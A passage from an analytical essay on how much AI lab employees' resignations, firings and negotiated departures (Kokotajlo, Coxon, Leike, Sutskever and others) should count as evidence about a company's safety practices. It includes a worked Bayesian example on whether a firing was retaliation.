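The financial cost of leaving also depends on the company's rules. OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity starts to vest from 12 months to six in April 2025, then abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A researcher who now quits OpenAI after four months probably keeps some equity, so an early resignation there is weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's. Former employees have also faced lower limits on selling their equity. CNBC found that in at least two OpenAI share sales, they could sell up to $2 million,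 while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

People who resign can have mixed motives too. Someone may leave because of boredom, a quarrel or a better offer, and mention only safety in the farewell post. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that sceptics also suspect AI companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and the suspicion hardly applies to him because he was leaving the industry and had no Anthropic shares.

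An employee who resigns chooses when to leave, so they can reread old memos and question colleagues first. A fired employee may lose access within minutes but usually hears at least some reason for the firing, while managers seldom tell someone who resigns what they thought of them. Either employee may know little about decisions made above them. Kokotajlo said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes after the 2023 board crisis.

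Confidentiality agreements limit what both dismissed and resigning employees can say. Kokotajlo took on no new obligations when he left, but the agreement he had signed on joining still bound him. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a vague warning comes from someone with nothing specific to report or from someone who isn't allowed to report it. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research in February 2026, he published a letter that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* described as expressing deep concern for "something". William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit.

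One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people who had signed secret non-disparagement agreements should not hold jobs in which others might mistake their silence about a company for approval.

Employees accused of misconduct have to be more specific than those who resign, because they are answering a particular charge. Korbak had to explain his work with METR, and Wang had to explain how she came to open an executive's email. The firings have therefore produced more details that someone could check against records, though the company usually holds those records.

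### The fired employee's grievance

People who have just lost a job have a reason to believe they lost it for something honourable. An engineer who missed deadlines all year and complained about safety once may sincerely remember the complaint as the turning point. Kokotajlo and Coxon had no dismissal to explain. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to a fired employee's unsupported opinion of the managers' motives. They should be equally cautious about the managers' account, because the managers are defending themselves against a public accusation.

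This objection does not apply to documents written before the firing. If Aschenbrenner's security memo were published with its original date, nobody could argue that he had made up the concern out of resentment at being fired. The warning he says he received from human resources would be more useful, because OpenAI would have written it before it had a firing to justify.

Early documents can still mislead. An employee can publish only the messages that help their case, and a memo cannot show what the manager thought when reading it.

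A resignation can leave the same gap. Kokotajlo spoke to Altman about safety well before he quit, but the public knows about the conversation only because he described it afterwards.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from a survey or any of the real cases. They also can't be estimated from the success rates of whistleblowers in other industries.

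Suppose an outsider hears that an AI company has fired a safety researcher. Knowing nothing else, she puts the chance that a safety concern helped cause the firing at 30 per cent. By that estimate, a concern would have helped cause 300 of every 1,000 such firings.

She then learns that the researcher had raised concerns before being fired. She gives this a probability of 0.9 if a concern helped cause the firing, rather than 1, because managers sometimes punish people for concerns they only suspect them of having. She gives it 0.4 if no concern played a part, because many safety staff raise concerns. Finally, documents confirm that the researcher broke a specific rule. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if a concern helped cause the firing and 0.7 if it didn't.

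| What she knows | Concern helped cause the firing | Concern played no part | Chance that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fired a safety researcher | 300 | 700 | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| The researcher had raised concerns | 300 × 0.9 = 270 | 700 × 0.4 = 280 | 270 ÷ 550 = 49% |
| Documents confirm a breach | 270 × 0.3 = 81 | 280 × 0.7 = 196 | 81 ÷ 277 = 29% |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if retaliation is the true explanation, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. For the earlier concerns it is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which makes retaliation more likely. For the breach it is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, which makes retaliation less likely. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.96, so her estimate barely changes.

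The 0.3 is the most doubtful number, because a company that looks for a breach may well find one. If the probability is 0.6 instead, the last row contains 162 and 196, and the chance that the concern helped cause the firing is 45 per cent. At 0.7, the breach would be equally likely under either explanation, and her estimate would stay at 49 per cent. Two people who agree on every document can therefore disagree about the firing because they disagree about how easily a company can find a breach when it looks for one.

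Mixed motives complicate the calculation, because "helped cause the firing" covers them as well as pure pretexts. Suppose that 90 of the 270 firings had mixed motives and that the concern was the whole reason for the other 180. Documents confirm a breach in 70 per cent of the mixed cases, the same as in honest dismissals, but in only 10 per cent of the other 180. That gives 63 mixed cases and 18 others with a confirmed breach, which add up to the same 81. A confirmed breach therefore lowers the chance that the concern was the whole reason from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent, but raises the chance of mixed motives from 16 per cent to about 23 per cent.

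The calculation also doesn't show how much the concern contributed to the dismissal, because it counts both a manager's mild annoyance and a decisive grudge as contributing.

### Forced resignations, negotiated departures and dissolved teams

Some exits are hard to classify because the employee resigned under pressure. A manager may tell someone to resign or be fired, or may make the job unbearable. American courts treat a resignation as a dismissal, called constructive discharge, if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave. Google and Gebru still disagree about whether she resigned.

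A forced resignation can be as good evidence of retaliation as a firing, but it is harder to recognise because the company doesn't have to give a reason that anyone could later test, and the employee may prefer to tell her next employer that she resigned.

Both sides choose a negotiated departure, and they often agree to keep quiet about it. According to Business Insider, Sutskever's position at OpenAI had been uncertain since he tried to remove Altman. He did not explain his reasons when he left in May 2024. The Vox reporter Kelsey Piper later wrote that his non-disparagement agreement was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise him. His silence was therefore not evidence that he was content. Leike left on the same day and criticised OpenAI's safety culture that Friday.

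Dissolving the superalignment team after they left was the company's decision, like a firing, but it affected a whole area of research and did not necessarily put anyone out of a job. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a new safety and security committee that month. The dissolution is better evidence of the company's priorities than of its tolerance of critics. Judging those priorities would require knowing how many people and how much computing power the research had before and afterwards.

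Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He had left four months earlier, so he may have miscounted, and OpenAI gave no figure in its published reply. He did not think the others had coordinated their exits, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

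### Why an absence of firings proves little

If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, about 14 people left, and OpenAI is known to have fired at most two of them. Counting only firings would have missed nearly all of these departures. A company can have fired no critics because it tolerates them, because they keep quiet, or because they leave first.

A company may also have few critics to begin with. Kokotajlo warned that the majority's opinion and the staff's own incentives shape what people at an AI company consider reasonable. Open agreement can be misleading too. Mowshowitz argued that if the people who refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign were then treated badly, others probably signed to protect themselves. In that case, the fact that 95 per cent signed would be weak evidence of how many believed in the letter.

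Critics can keep their jobs and still lose their influence. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI warned in 2024 that product staff would not invite colleagues who might "scuttle" a launch to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that people there had sought her opinion on the ethics of launches, knowing she could delay them. She was describing her own employer, but an example of managers consulting a critic is better evidence of tolerance than a year without firings.

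Hubinger's reply to Coxon is another such example, since he publicly admitted that Anthropic had no plan for a problem he was in charge of. There is no report that the company punished him. But a company that tolerates criticism at one time may not tolerate it later. Korbak publicly praised OpenAI in September 2026 for allowing him to criticise it, and the company, whatever its reason, fired him about three weeks later.

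### How much an exit should change an outsider's mind

Mowshowitz thinks the 2024 departures from OpenAI should worry people because there were so many. Several departures are stronger evidence than one if people decided separately, and Kokotajlo's remark that nobody had coordinated them suggests that they did. But the researchers worked together, lived through the same board crisis and probably discussed whether to leave, so their seven departures are weaker evidence than seven independent judgements would be.

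Some prominent researchers would have concluded almost nothing from the resignations. Goldman reported that in 2024 Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought people exaggerated AI's threat to humanity and that AGI was decades away. On that view, the people who resigned had acted on a mistaken theory. Progress since then has made "decades" much harder to defend, though fast progress does not by itself show that any particular company is careless.

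Coxon's critics wanted evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and said that without specific instances of negligence, his warning would produce fear and "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, since he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini largely agreed, but she disagreed that he had done more harm than good. She thought his lack of detail might even make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel they had to prove everything.

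The size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's similar message in 2024 and about one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes some of the difference to public anger about data centres. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence.

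A resignation is stronger evidence against a company if it would have been unlikely had the company been behaving well. Coxon's would still have been fairly likely, because he objected to private companies racing to build superintelligence, an objection he could have made at any leading laboratory. Kokotajlo's complaint was more specific to OpenAI, which he said had never made the investment in safety he expected. Leike gave a similar reason weeks later, and OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged people from saying such things. Kokotajlo's resignation should therefore change an outsider's opinion of OpenAI more than Coxon's changes their opinion of Anthropic, even though far more people read about Coxon's.
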